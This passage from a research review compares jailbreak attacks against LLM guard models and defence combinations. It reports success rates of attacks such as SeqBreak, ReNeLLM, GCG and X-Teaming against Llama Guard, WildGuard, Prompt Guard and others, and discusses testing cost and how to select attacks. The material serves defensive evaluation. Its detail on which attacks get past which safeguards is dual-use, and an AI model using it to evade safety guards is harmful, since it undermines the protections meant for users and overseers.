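The output guards' averages are closer together, and their order is less certain. WildGuard averaged 70.8%, GuardReasoner 67.2% and Llama Guard 3 67.0%. Without SeqBreak the order reverses, to 83.1% for Llama Guard 3, 81.9% for GuardReasoner and 79.1% for WildGuard. SeqBreak succeeded on 97% of requests against Llama Guard 3 and on 60% to 65% against WildGuard, a difference that outweighs Llama Guard 3's higher average on the other four attacks. SeqBreak is the only disguise in the set, so the choice among these three guards depends heavily on one attack from its group. Adding Code, Flip or MultiJail might have confirmed the order or changed it.

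### Different weaknesses behind the same average

Grouping the attacks before choosing among them was a good decision, as two of the set-ups show particularly well. Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and GuardReasoner together on the output have an average reduction of 86.7%. So do Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard on the input. The remaining successes are quite different:

| Attack | Three output guards, Vicuna / GPT-3.5 | Two input guards, Vicuna / GPT-3.5 |
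|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 3% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| DSN | 7% / 7% | 3% / 3% |
| Refusal | 1% / 2% | 0% / 0% |
| SeqBreak | 53% / 51% | 9% / 10% |
| ReNeLLM | 4% / 2% | 43% / 57% |

SeqBreak gets past the output guards on about half of the requests, and ReNeLLM gets past the input guards about as often. If Luo and Han had taken the five attacks with the highest averages regardless of group, they would have kept SeqBreak, Code, ReNeLLM, Flip and Adaptive, a set with three disguises and no suffix attack of the kind that perplexity filters detect. By taking attacks from several groups, they found that input and output guards miss different attacks, which is the best argument in their results for using both.

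SeqBreak and ReNeLLM also had the most tries, 36 and 80, compared with 15 for Adaptive and DSN and five for Refusal. Part of their success against the guards could therefore come from the extra tries. A rough check is possible because Luo and Han also report the average success of a single run, in which an attack tries each of its versions once.

The kind of attack matters, as well as the number of tries. A run of SeqBreak, which takes three tries, succeeded against the three output guards on 13.5% of requests to Vicuna and 26% of those to GPT-3.5. DSN, with five tries, succeeded on less than 5%. Against the two input guards, ReNeLLM succeeded more often with 20 tries (16.5% and 25.8%) than SeqBreak did with 36 (9% and 10%).

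The number of tries still greatly affects how much a defence lowers the ASR. Llama Guard 3 lowered SeqBreak's ASR on Vicuna from 51.7% to 35.3%, or by about a third, when the attacker had a single run, but only from 100% to 97% when the attacker had 36 tries.

A large budget can even make a useful defence look almost worthless. With 36 tries, SeqBreak succeeded on 96% and 98% of requests when a self-reminder was the only defence. But when Luo and Han added the reminder to the two input guards and three output guards of their security recommendation, SeqBreak's ASR fell from 19% to 5% on Vicuna and from 15% to 6% on GPT-3.5. The reminder had also helped by itself against single runs on Vicuna, cutting their success rate from 51.7% to 31.3%, but 36 tries were enough to make up for that reduction.

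Adding the reminder, however, raised ReNeLLM's ASR from 1% to 5% on Vicuna and to 7% on GPT-3.5. Luo and Han warn that a defence that alters the prompt may also change how the output guard behaves, and something similar may have happened here. This result is also a reason not to predict how well combined defences will work from their individual scores.

In the combination tests, Prompt Guard 2 and GPT-OSS-safeguard stopped Adaptive completely on both models, but when two output guards were added, Adaptive succeeded on 3% of requests to each model. This is hard to explain. Output guards that can only block should not create new successes, and random sampling in the target model can't account for them if the input guards reject the same prompts each time. Luo and Han do not comment on this. Refusal's success rate also rose, from zero to 2% on one model and 1% on the other. Setting all four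 figures back to zero would raise the average for their second recommendation by only about one percentage point, from 94.6% to 95.5%, so the anomaly hardly affects their conclusions.

### New models and requests, but the same five attacks

Luo and Han then tested whether their recommendations hold beyond Vicuna and GPT-3.5. They ran the three combinations on two more recent models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with 200 requests from another benchmark, only 13.5% of which overlapped with the original list. The average reductions were similar:

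| Recommended for | Vicuna and GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 97.4% | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| Quality of answers | 94.6% | 92.3% | 96.1% |
| Low memory | 86.7% | 90.4% | 84.8% |

The Gemini results are stronger evidence than those from GPT-5.4-mini. Four of the five attacks succeeded on at least 66.5% of requests to the undefended Gemini model, and the fifth, DSN, succeeded on 28.5%. On GPT-5.4-mini, only Adaptive (74%) and ReNeLLM (52%) often succeeded without a defence, so the perfect score there depends mainly on those two attacks.

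The weaknesses carried over to the newer models, as did the averages. ReNeLLM still succeeded against the low-memory combination on 21.5% of requests to GPT-5.4-mini and 57% of those to the Gemini model. SeqBreak was the only attack that still got past the security combination on Gemini. The same attacks cause trouble on four different models, which suggests that the five attacks expose lasting properties of these guards and not just quirks of the two older models.

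Luo and Han conclude that the combinations "generalize beyond the evaluated LLMs and attack queries". This is fair for models and requests, but the test reused the attack methods originally selected, so it can't show what that selection missed. A more direct check would have been to run GCG, AmpleGCG, Code, Flip and MultiJail against the three recommended combinations on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, where all five are known to succeed without a defence. That would have added 30 ASRs to the 410 that Luo and Han already measured.

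## Experiments that run every attack against every defence

Luo and Han dropped 14 of their 19 attacks before testing any defence, so their results can't show how well those 14 would have worked against the defences. An experiment that runs every attack on its list against every defence can show whether the attacks that work best on undefended models still work best once a defence is in place.

### Three full grids

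Early benchmarks usually covered only part of the grid of attacks, defences and models. In *PANDAGUARD*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compare their benchmark with four others. They list HarmBench, from 2024, with 18 attacks and 33 models but no defences, and AISafetyLab, a later toolkit, with 13 attacks and 16 defences but only one model. JailbreakBench contributed a list of 100 harmful requests that later studies could share. Shen and colleagues use this list throughout, and Wang and colleagues use it for six of their nine attacks.

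| | *JailbreakRadar* | Shen and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks run against defences | 16 | 20 (the paper counts 19) | 9 |
| Defences | 8, alone and all together | 9 | 9 guards in 13 set-ups |
| Target models | 9 | 49 | 2 |
| Requests or prompts per attack | 160 | 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Prompts used against the defences | apparently replayed | not stated | 6 attacks replayed, 3 run again |

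Attack budgets differ both between the grids and within each one. *JailbreakRadar* allows up to 50 revisions per request for attacks that revise their prompts, 500 steps for two suffix optimisers, and a single try for fixed templates. Wang and colleagues allow 500 steps for the suffix optimiser GCG, up to 200 queries for LLM-Fuzzer, which mutates hand-written templates, and one try per prompt for templates collected from the internet. As in Luo and Han's study, some attacks may therefore lead partly because they have larger budgets.

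Shen and colleagues use one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to generate the prompts for every attack that needs a model to write them. This keeps the comparison consistent but can weaken an attack that depends on access to its target. GCG succeeded on only 4% of requests in their grid, against 3% for plain requests. *JailbreakRadar* ran GCG directly on each open model, and it succeeded on 57%. The two studies also use different judges and requests, so the prompts don't account for the whole gap. Still, a researcher choosing attacks from Shen and colleagues' results would drop GCG, but might well keep it after seeing those in *JailbreakRadar*.

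### The order of attacks with and without a defence

*JailbreakRadar* reports that attacks built on known templates do well on undefended models but are easy to stop. The table gives each attack's average ASR without a defence, with three of the defences, and with all eight at once. Prompt Guard is the predecessor of the classifier in Luo and Han's study. Erase-and-check deletes parts of a prompt and examines what remains.

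| Attack | Known template | No defence | Prompt Guard | Erase-and-check | Llama Guard 3 | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAA | yes | 87% | 0% | 6% | 10% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | yes | 70% | 0% | 1% | 36% | 0% |
| TAP | no | 65% | 59% | 35% | 38% | 19% |
| PAIR | no | 64% | 56% | 33% | 33% | 16% |
| DrAttack | no | 63% | 57% | 58% | 41% | 36% |
| AIM | yes | 62% | 0% | 3% | 33% | 0% |
| GPTFuzz | yes | 58% | 1% | 30% | 18% | 0% |
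| GCG | no | 57% | 12% | 46% | 17% | 2% |
| MasterKey | yes | 56% | 0% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| COLD | no | 45% | 39% | 34% | 25% | 17% |
| DevMode v2 | yes | 43% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| DevMode Ranti | yes | 43% | 0% | 4% | 6% | 0% |
| AdvPrompter | no | 34% | 29% | 24% | 12% | 4% |
| Zulu | no | 30% | 29% | 30% | 24% | 4% |
| Combination | no | 28% | 28% | 10% | 15% | 6% |
| Base64 | no | 16% | 16% | 15% | 3% | 2% |

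LAA, which seems to be the method that Luo and Han call Adaptive, is the strongest attack on undefended models. It drops to joint last against Prompt Guard, as does AutoDAN, which evolves new prompts from a hand-written one. DrAttack, which breaks a request into harmless-looking pieces, rises from fifth place to first when all eight defences are on.

The seven attacks built on known templates averaged 60% without a defence, and the four that *JailbreakRadar* singles out as still effective (DrAttack, COLD, PAIR and TAP) averaged 59%. With all eight defences, the averages were 0% and 22%, a difference that could not be predicted from the undefended scores.

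Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on how far the order changes. Rank the attacks by ASR without the defence, rank them again with it, and let d be the difference between an attack's two ranks. With n attacks and no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

It is 1 if the order stays the same, −1 if it reverses, and near 0 if the first ranking says nothing about the second. Tied attacks share the average of their ranks, and ρ is then the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. The values below are arithmetic from the published averages:

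| Defence in *JailbreakRadar* | Rank correlation with undefended ASR |
|---|---|
| Self-reminder | 0.99 |
| OpenAI moderation filter | 0.99 |
| Perplexity filter | 0.90 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.88 |
| Llama Guard | 0.81 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.59 |
| Erase-and-check | 0.12 |
| Prompt Guard | −0.04 |
| All eight together | −0.06 |

Attacks keep their undefended ranking when a defence has little effect. The self-reminder lowers every attack's ASR by only 3 to 9 points, and the moderation filter lowers it by almost nothing, so neither can change the ranking much. Prompt Guard, erase-and-check and Llama Guard 3 have the lowest average ASRs of the eight defences, and also the lowest correlations. Undefended scores are therefore a poor guide to how attacks will rank against defences effective enough to use, though they are a good guide for weak ones.

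These correlations are rough. With 16 attacks, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation beyond ±0.5 about one time in twenty. The attacks' averages also cover different sets of models, because four of the attacks need access to a model's internals and *JailbreakRadar* could run them only on the five open models. Leaving out those four raises the correlation for all eight defences together from −0.06 to 0.13, which is still close to zero.

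The list of requests is a more serious weakness. Plain requests, with no attack, succeeded 42% of the time overall and 94% of the time in the category on disclosing the use of AI. Four of the 16 attacks did worse than plain requests. The list is almost certainly the one of 160 prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised for including harmless ones, so the high ASRs against some guards may overstate how much harm gets past them.

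Wang and colleagues' experiments provide a check on the previous results because they use different requests, a different judge and mostly different attacks. The next table shows their results on Vicuna for four guards that examine only the input.

| Attack | Prompts | No defence | Llama Guard | Prompt Guard | WildGuard | GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | run again | 96% | 97% | 98% | 92% | 94% |
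| GCG | replayed | 89% | 37% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| LLM-Fuzzer | run again | 82% | 81% | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| DrAttack | replayed | 78% | 65% | 77% | 33% | 15% |
| AutoDAN | replayed | 66% | 46% | 24% | 1% | 2% |
| TAP | run again | 53% | 63% | 57% | 4% | 5% |
| Templates from the internet | replayed | 47% | 19% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| MultiJail (Bengali) | replayed | 25% | 25% | 25% | 19% | 6% |
| ActorAttack | replayed | 24% | 22% | 24% | 15% | 14% |

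The rank correlations with the undefended scores are 0.77 for Llama Guard, 0.23 for Prompt Guard, 0.12 for WildGuard and 0.04 for GuardReasoner (calculated from the unrounded scores). With only nine attacks, chance can produce values up to about 0.7, so the exact figures mean little. But the pattern is the same as in *JailbreakRadar*, in that the weakest of the three more general guards, Llama Guard, best preserves the attacks' undefended order.

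The two grids also agree on some individual results, such as Prompt Guard stopping template attacks but letting DrAttack and TAP through. But X-Teaming is the strongest attack on Vicuna both without a defence and with each of the 13 guard set-ups. It uses several cooperating language models to plan a conversation, write its messages and revise them. In this case, choosing the strongest attack on undefended Vicuna would also have identified the strongest attack against the guards.

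The order of the attacks changes less in Shen and colleagues' grid. The correlations, calculated from scores rounded to whole percentages, are at least 0.79 for seven of the nine defences. The exceptions are paraphrasing, in which a model rewords the prompt before the target sees it (0.48), and a related method that rewords several copies (0.51). Paraphrasing changes the order because it removes the prompt's exact wording but keeps its meaning. The strongest attack, a template with a suffix found by random search, fell from 35% to 5%, and one of the personas fell from 15% to 0%. An attack that puts the request in the past tense fell only from 20% to 15%.

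### Which defence would have won

A change in the ranking of attacks matters only if it changes what we conclude about the defences. For *JailbreakRadar*, we can imagine a researcher testing the defences with only the attacks that were strongest against undefended models. All figures are calculated from the table above, and the best in each row is in bold.

| | Prompt Guard | Erase-and-check | Llama Guard 3 |
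|---|---|---|---|
| Average ASR, top two attacks | **0%** | 3.5% | 23% |
| Average ASR, top five attacks | 34.4% | **26.6%** | 31.6% |
| Average ASR, all 16 attacks | **20.4%** | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Average ASR reduction, all 16 attacks | 52.5% | 54.5% | **56.7%** |
| Worst-case ASR, all 16 attacks | 59% | 58% | **41%** |

Prompt Guard looks perfect against the top two attacks but comes last of the three defences against the top five. Against the full list, the three have nearly equal averages, but Llama Guard 3 is clearly ahead in the worst case. None of the other five defences would have ranked first in any of these rows.

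The cut-off also affects the ranking of defences arbitrarily. DrAttack ranks fifth on undefended models with a 63% success rate and AIM sixth with 62%, a gap far too small to be meaningful. Yet against Prompt Guard, DrAttack succeeds on 57% of requests and AIM on none. If the two had swapped places, the top five attacks would have had an average success rate of 23% against Prompt Guard, which would have moved up to second.

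On Vicuna, the top three attacks in the grid of Wang and colleagues show almost no difference between three of the input guards, with average ASRs of 31% for WildGuard, 33% for GuardReasoner and 34% for Prompt Guard. X-Teaming beats all three guards, and the other two attacks beat none of them. Over all nine attacks, the averages are 18.5% for WildGuard, 15.6% for GuardReasoner and 34.3% for Prompt Guard, so GuardReasoner does better than WildGuard, and both do far better than Prompt Guard. A researcher who kept only the top three attacks would have dropped DrAttack, TAP and AutoDAN, which reveal most of Prompt Guard's weakness.

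The effect is milder in the grid of Shen and colleagues. Paraphrasing has the lowest average ASR over all 20 attacks, and it would also have ranked first, or tied for first, if only the strongest one, two or three attacks had been used. But the selection would have exaggerated its lead. Over the two strongest attacks, paraphrasing averages 4.5%, against 13% for a defence in which a model checks for harmful content. Over all 20 attacks, the averages are 4.3% and 5.1%, and both defences have a worst case of 15%.

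In the same study, the choice of judge changes the result much more than the choice of attacks. When GPT-4o judged the answers, paraphrasing lowered the average ASR from 12% to 4%, the best result of any defence. When a simple search for refusal phrases replaced GPT-4o, paraphrasing appeared to raise ASR from 45% to 68%. The models evidently gave unhelpful answers to many of the reworded prompts without using a refusal phrase, and the search counted these as successful attacks. In a full grid scored with this search, one of the best defences would have ranked near the bottom, whatever attacks the grid contained.

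### Replaying prompts and running attacks again

Wang and colleagues clearly explain how they made the prompts for each attack. Three sets of prompts are fixed, and every guard and model receives them. GCG, AutoDAN and DrAttack generate prompts for each target model, and every guard on that model receives the same prompts. TAP, LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming run separately against each guarded system, so they can respond to the guard's refusals.

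*JailbreakRadar* is less explicit, but its results suggest that it replayed prompts generated against undefended models. PAIR and TAP involve a good deal of chance, so a new run would normally move their scores slightly up or down. Yet both scored exactly the same against the perplexity filter as they had without a defence. None of the study's 144 defended averages is higher than its undefended counterpart.

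Rerunning an attack against a defence did not help much by itself. LLM-Fuzzer's success rate fell from 82% to between 1% and 4% against three of the four input guards above, despite its 200 queries. TAP's fell to about 5% against the two strongest guards. DrAttack, which used unrevised prompts, did better than both against WildGuard and GuardReasoner. A likely reason is that a guard returns the same stock refusal to every blocked prompt, which gives the attacking program little information about what to change.

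X-Teaming kept nearly all its successes, but it differs from the other attacks in both adapting and spreading the request over a conversation. ActorAttack also uses a conversation, but a fixed one, and it kept about 60% of its successes against GuardReasoner, compared with 98% for X-Teaming and 9% for TAP (arithmetic). Both features may matter, but the grid cannot separate their effects because it has no version of X-Teaming with frozen prompts.

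New runs also add noise, sometimes a worrying amount. TAP succeeded on 53% of requests to undefended Vicuna, but on 83% with a perplexity filter that let all of TAP's prompts through. With 100 requests, chance would rarely produce a 30-point gap between two runs of the same attack. Something else must have differed, and the undefended figure may be much too low. Replacing it with 83% would move TAP from sixth place to third on the undefended model, though GuardReasoner's correlation would stay at 0.04.

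An attack's score on an undefended model can also be badly misleading when the defence changes the prompt. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, alters random characters in each, and decides by a vote over the answers. ActorAttack was the weakest of the nine attacks on undefended Vicuna, with a 24% success rate, but reached 88% with SmoothLLM in place. On Llama 3 it rose from 23% to 89% and became the most successful attack. Wang and colleagues do not discuss the jump, which could come from a fault in how the defence handles conversations or in the scoring. If the jump is real, keeping only the attacks that are strong on undefended models would have removed the one that is most effective against SmoothLLM.

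The results on Llama 3 also show why a complete grid can contain little information. Without a guard, six of the nine attacks succeeded on at most 13% of requests, so a guard had little to prevent. GuardReasoner's average ASR as an input guard was 13.5%, and X-Teaming alone accounts for about 10 of those percentage points (calculated for this report).

### Attacks missing from the grids

Even a full grid covers only a small part of the published attacks. *JailbreakRadar* counts more than 200 known jailbreak attacks and calls testing them all in one paper infeasible. The 17 it tests are less than a tenth of them. The three lists also overlap, with GCG, AutoDAN and TAP on all of them. Only Wang and colleagues' grid includes an attack like X-Teaming, so the other two don't show the weakness that dominates its results.

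Lists also go out of date as new attacks appear, and *Jailbreak Foundry* points out that researchers keep retuning and combining old attacks into stronger ones. Its remedy is to have AI agents plan, write and check the code for each published attack. The agents could consult official code for 22 of its 30 attacks, and the other eight came from papers without any.

The rebuilt attacks' ASRs typically differed from the published ones by 5.7 points, and single attacks ranged from 16 points below the published score to 20 above. The mean difference was only 0.26 points because high and low results cancel out. Gaps of this size between rebuilt and published scores are enough to reorder the middle of most tables, including the four attacks between 62% and 65% in *JailbreakRadar*. The project also took only papers that report results on one of two common request lists, so its collection is not a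 neutral sample of new work either. Because its standard test includes no added defences, it can't show whether the attacks that old lists miss would get past a guard.

Xu and colleagues deal with the problem by choosing their 13 attacks to represent the main categories. Some balancing is necessary because 23 of the 34 methods in their survey fall into just three of seven types: those guided by a model's internal signals or output probabilities, those based on human strategies such as persuasion, and those in which another language model writes the prompts. Only five work through several rounds, and only two shuffle or perturb the text. A grid built from whatever attacks were available would include many similar attacks of some types and almost none of others, so its averages would reflect which types researchers publish most often.

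However, one attack may not represent the rest of its category. Xu and colleagues put GCG and AutoDAN in the same category, whereas *JailbreakRadar* separates them because GCG produces its prompts using feedback from the model's internals, while AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines prompts. GCG still succeeded on 46% of requests against erase-and-check and AutoDAN on 1%, so a researcher who tested only one of the two could have reported either figure.

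The attacks in these three grids came from earlier work, and none were newly designed against the defences being tested. Some were designed with a type of defence in mind. AutoDAN, for example, was meant to produce readable prompts that would get past perplexity filters, and such a filter did not lower its ASR in any of the three grids. But most of the attacks were not adapted to any of the defences. The attack programs that were rerun in the study by Wang and colleagues were general ones, used unchanged against every guard. *JailbreakRadar* recommends giving less priority to attacks that start from known templates, since guards stop them so easily. Its results support this for the published templates, which may well be in a guard's training data, but they don't settle whether the same search programs would fail if they started from a new template.

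In *JailbreakRadar*, the perplexity filter cut GCG's ASR from 57% to 9% but left COLD's at 45%. Both attacks use a model's internals to optimise their prompts, but COLD produces more natural text. An attacker who knew about the filter would choose COLD, although GCG is stronger on an undefended model.

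## What exhaustive testing costs and how it can be reduced

The full grids show that a short list of attacks can miss what matters most about a defence, but Luo and Han rule out exhaustive testing as too expensive. Several studies report what their tests cost, and Luo and Han describe their experiment in enough detail to estimate what the missing tests would have added.

### Reported costs

Luo and Han estimate that their whole project took about 2,200 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour. Xu, Liu and Liu (2024) used about 55,000 GPU-hours for the roughly 354 experiments in *Bag of Tricks*, and put the total cost at $65,000. They ran seven attacks against six defences and also tested how details such as model size and the wording of the system prompt affect an attack. Shen and colleagues report that their grid used more than three billion tokens of text.

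The first two totals differ far more than the number of results does. Dividing each total by its number of results gives an average of about four GPU-hours for each of the more than 500 ASRs Luo and Han measured, and about 155 for each experiment in *Bag of Tricks*. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different processors and some of Luo and Han's target models ran on their providers' computers. Still, a gap this wide must come mostly from what each experiment involved.

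Shen and colleagues' total averages about 3,000 tokens for each request in each combination of attack, defence and model (calculated for this report). That is enough for a long prompt and an answer, or a few short exchanges, but not for a search that tries hundreds of prompts.

### Why some attacks cost hundreds of times more than others

The compute an attack needs depends mainly on how it finds its prompt. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) counts the forward passes in each attack. A forward pass is one run of a model over text, either to score it or to produce one more token. With its default settings, GCG needs 256,000 forward passes per request, mostly to compare candidate suffixes, plus 500 backward passes to find promising changes. PAIR uses the target and an attacker model to generate up to 60 texts each. At 500 tokens per text, that takes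 up to 60,000 forward passes, plus the compute for judging the responses.

By the same count, a single try with a ready-made template takes 500 passes, about a five-hundredth of GCG's total. Some passes take more compute than others, so the ratio is only a guide. But it explains how Luo and Han, who mostly replayed prepared prompts, could run so many tests.

The number of tries also varies widely. The settings that Xu, Liu and Liu list for published attacks range from one query per request for templates collected from the internet to 400 for TAP and 1,000 for GPTFuzzer. Luo and Han gave TAP and GPTFuzzer 80 each. Setting the same limit for every attack in a group makes the comparison fairer and reduces the number of queries, but it may also have held back these two attacks, which were designed for longer searches and which Luo and Han dropped.

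Defences also add to the computation needed for testing. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, defences that query the model several times, such as SmoothLLM, used up to five times as many tokens as the undefended model.

Some obvious ways to save money or memory can weaken the attack. Xu, Liu and Liu found that stronger attacker models produced more successful prompts, so replacing a commercial attacker model with a small open one can lower the ASR. Compressing the target model to save memory can also change the result. When Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on a small Llama 3.1 model, the ASR was 77% at the usual numerical precision and 71% with the weights stored in eight bits.

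### What the other 14 attacks would have cost

Luo and Han's five chosen attacks together use up to 151 tries per request, and all 19 attacks would use up to 569. The figures in the table come from applying these limits to the 33 set-ups in which all the defences act at the same point, such as the input.

| | Five attacks | All 19 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tries per request | 151 | 569 |
| One set-up, two models, 100 requests | 30,200 | 113,800 |
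| All 33 set-ups | 996,600 | 3,755,400 |

The full grid would therefore have needed about 3.8 times as many queries. Even if these tests had used all 2,200 GPU-hours and the hours had grown in proportion to the queries, the total would have been about 8,300 GPU-hours, or 15% of what *Bag of Tricks* used. At the rate Xu, Liu and Liu paid, about $1.18 per GPU-hour, the full grid would have cost roughly $10,000 instead of $2,600.

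Prices for commercial access support the same conclusion. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, paid about $1,000 for 1.5 million queries to a wide range of models. At that rate, the extra 2.8 million queries would cost about $1,800. But they limited answers to 512 tokens, while Luo and Han allowed at least 2,048, so the actual cost could be several times higher.

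None of these estimates includes all the work of writing the prompts, which matters most for TAP, PAP and GPTFuzzer. These three attacks also account for 240 of the 418 extra tries. Without them, the grid would need 2.2 times as many queries as the original five attacks and almost no new work by attacker models.

So "prohibitively expensive" looks too strong for a grid of mostly replayed prompts. It better describes a grid in which every optimiser starts again for every defence. Running only GCG, AmpleGCG, Code, Flip and MultiJail against the three recommended combinations would have taken just 82,800 queries, about 8% of the total for the five chosen attacks.

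Exhaustive testing faces two obstacles besides expense, especially with the newest commercial models. Luo and Han point out that providers may apply stricter filters to accounts that repeatedly break their rules, so in a long test, later attacks could face a stronger defence than earlier ones. In pilot runs, the newest models also resisted nearly every attack, which would have left few successful attacks for an added defence to prevent.

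### Reusing answers for guards

Testing a guard that only blocks prompts or answers doesn't require new answers from the target model. Researchers can save the prompts and answers from the undefended model and run each guard on them to see which it would have blocked. Luo and Han seem to have done this for some attacks. Their target models answered with some randomness, yet the perplexity filter's single-run scores for Adaptive and SeqBreak match the undefended scores to two decimal places on both models.

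Fifteen of Luo and Han's 19 attacks use suffixes or templates prepared in advance, with a total of 249 tries per request. By the end of the selection stage, they had 49,800 answers to these attacks from Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Checking them with all four output guards would have taken about 200,000 guard decisions and no further queries to either model. Input guards need even less work, because many tries repeat the same prompt, and the 15 attacks have only about 4,800 different prompts for the 100 requests. These totals are all calculated.

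The same decisions can also be used to work out what any combination of guards would do, since an answer gets through only if every guard passes it. For fixed prompts, this method loses only the random variation of a second run, and defended scores can no longer exceed undefended ones. It does not work for attacks such as TAP, whose next prompt depends on the last reply, or for defences that change the prompt and so lead to new answers.

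### Testing every combination of defences

Adding an attack to a study increases the testing budget for each set-up by the budget of that attack. If a study tests every combination of defences, adding a defence doubles the number of combinations, because each existing one can be tested with or without the new defence.

Luo and Han's 15 defences give 17 options to include or leave out, because WildGuard and OpenAI's moderation filter can each check the input, the output or both. That allows 2^17 − 1 = 131,071 different sets, even ignoring the order of prompt modifications. By calculation, running all 19 attacks against every set on two models would take almost 15 billion queries, so "prohibitively expensive" is a fair description in this case.

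Luo and Han's shortcut is to combine only the set-ups that did well at each point. They acknowledge that this can miss the best combination, since two set-ups that do poorly alone may work well together.

Reusing answers would allow a much wider search. Of the defences that reached the attack stage, only four modify the prompt. These four can be arranged in 65 sequences, counting the one that uses none of them. With the 15 fixed-prompt attacks, the target models would answer about 3.2 million prompts, and the four output guards would make about 13 million decisions. The results would cover every set that can be built from the twelve defence placements that reached this stage. The experiment would still be large, but it would need far fewer than billions of queries.

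### Running attacks in sequence

Another way to reduce testing is to stop attacking a request once an attack has succeeded on it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) applies this approach to image classifiers with a tool called AutoAttack, which combines four methods of making small changes to an image so that a classifier mislabels it. Each method runs only on images that the classifier still labels correctly after the earlier methods. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 defended classifiers and found almost all less robust than their developers had reported.

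For jailbreaks, a tester would run the first attack on all requests, set aside those on which it succeeds, and pass the rest to the next attack. If attack i has a budget of c_i tries, and u_i is the share of requests still unbroken when it starts, the cost per request is at most

c_1 × u_1 + c_2 × u_2 + … + c_n × u_n.

Testers should therefore start with the attacks that need little compute and those most likely to succeed. The order does not change what the test measures, which is the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds.

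Running attacks in sequence and stopping at the first success saves more tries the weaker the defence is. Adaptive succeeded on every request to Vicuna behind a perplexity filter, so a tester who started with it would have needed at most 15 tries per request instead of 151. Against Luo and Han's security combination, the first four attacks would have failed on at least 94% of requests to Vicuna, leaving those requests for ReNeLLM, which takes the most tries of the five. Even with ReNeLLM last, the test would have needed about 146 of the 151 tries (calculated from the published ASRs).

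Sequential testing does not give the tester a separate ASR for each attack. An attack that runs fifth faces only the requests that the first four could not break, so its score is a poor guide to how it would do alone. Without separate scores, nobody can calculate an average ASR reduction or see that input and output guards miss different attacks. Sequential testing is therefore better for testing whether a defence breaks than for comparing defences by type of attack.

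Judge errors also do more harm when attacks are run in sequence. If a jailbreak judge wrongly counts an answer as harmful, the tester sets the request aside, so later attacks can't correct the mistake. AutoAttack needs no judge, because a classifier's label can be checked directly against the true one. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking successes by hand when an attack gets many tries, and doing so would also help with a sequence of attacks.

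Testers can also stop running a single attack on a request once it succeeds. If every run of SeqBreak on undefended Vicuna had the average success rate of 51.7%, independently of the others, the attack would need about two runs per request on average (1 / 0.517 ≈ 1.9) instead of 12. The ASR for the full budget stays the same, but testers lose the success rate of a single run. In Luo and Han's results, that rate showed an effect of the self-reminder that the ASR over 36 tries had hidden.

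### Choosing a small set of attacks by its contribution

If a few attacks are used in place of many, they should complement one another. In *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) develop A-MESS, a method for choosing such a set. They use it to choose attacks for building a defence, as training data or as examples in the prompt, not for testing one.

The defence built from a set of attacks S has a safety score v(S). Adding attack a to the set changes the score by v(S ∪ {a}) − v(S), which is small if the set already contains a similar attack. The average of this change over all the orders in which the attacks could be added is the attack's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players.

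Attacks with the highest Shapley values don't necessarily make the best set, since two of them may be near-copies. One version of A-MESS therefore builds the set step by step, each time adding the attack that improves the current set most. Choosing k attacks out of n this way takes nk − k(k − 1)/2 evaluations. For five attacks out of 19, that works out to 85, compared with 11,628 for trying every possible set of five. The other version evaluates a sample of sets and trains a small model to predict the scores of the rest. With ten types of attack, a model trained on about 200 sets made predictions that had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the true scores of other sets.

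In an experiment with Ministral-3-8B, Zhou and colleagues scored each set by resistance to attacks and, with less weight, by willingness to answer harmless requests:

| Choice of attacks | Two attacks | Four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Random, average of five sets | 0.618 | 0.534 |
| Highest ASR on the undefended model | 0.572 | 0.861 |
| A-MESS | 0.854 | 0.940 |

Choosing by undefended ASR was slightly worse than choosing at random in one case and much better in the other. In a separate test on a Llama 3 model, the rank correlation between an attack's undefended ASR and its value for building a defence was 0.215. Role-play prompts never succeeded on the undefended model but ranked second among the ten attack types as examples for building a defence. With ten types, chance alone can produce correlations up to about 0.65, so this result doesn't rule out a moderate relationship.

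These findings do not apply directly to testing, because an attack can be an excellent training example and still reveal nothing about a finished guard. Zhou and colleagues say that A-MESS is less suitable for defences that do not depend on the chosen attacks. These include almost every defence that Luo and Han tested.

Researchers could still choose a complementary set of attacks if v(S) measured something else, such as how closely the set reproduces the results of a full grid. They would first run every attack against a few defences. They could then compare possible short lists without new queries and use the best one on later defences.

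In a small example from Luo and Han's results, Adaptive and ReNeLLM alone rank the four input guards in the same order as all five attacks do, but they reverse the order of the output guards, with average reductions of 76% for Llama Guard 3, 75% for GuardReasoner and 71% for WildGuard. Refusal and SeqBreak would have ranked both groups correctly (calculated from the published ASRs). A short list that works for the defences used to choose it may fail for a different kind, so testers would have to run the full grid on guards of each type and repeat it as new ones appear.

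### Predicting a score from similar models

Helm and colleagues reduce the number of prompts instead of the number of attack methods. They collected 79 models' answers to 2,622 prompts, most of them harmful, and asked how few of these prompts a new model would have to answer for them to estimate its overall ASR.

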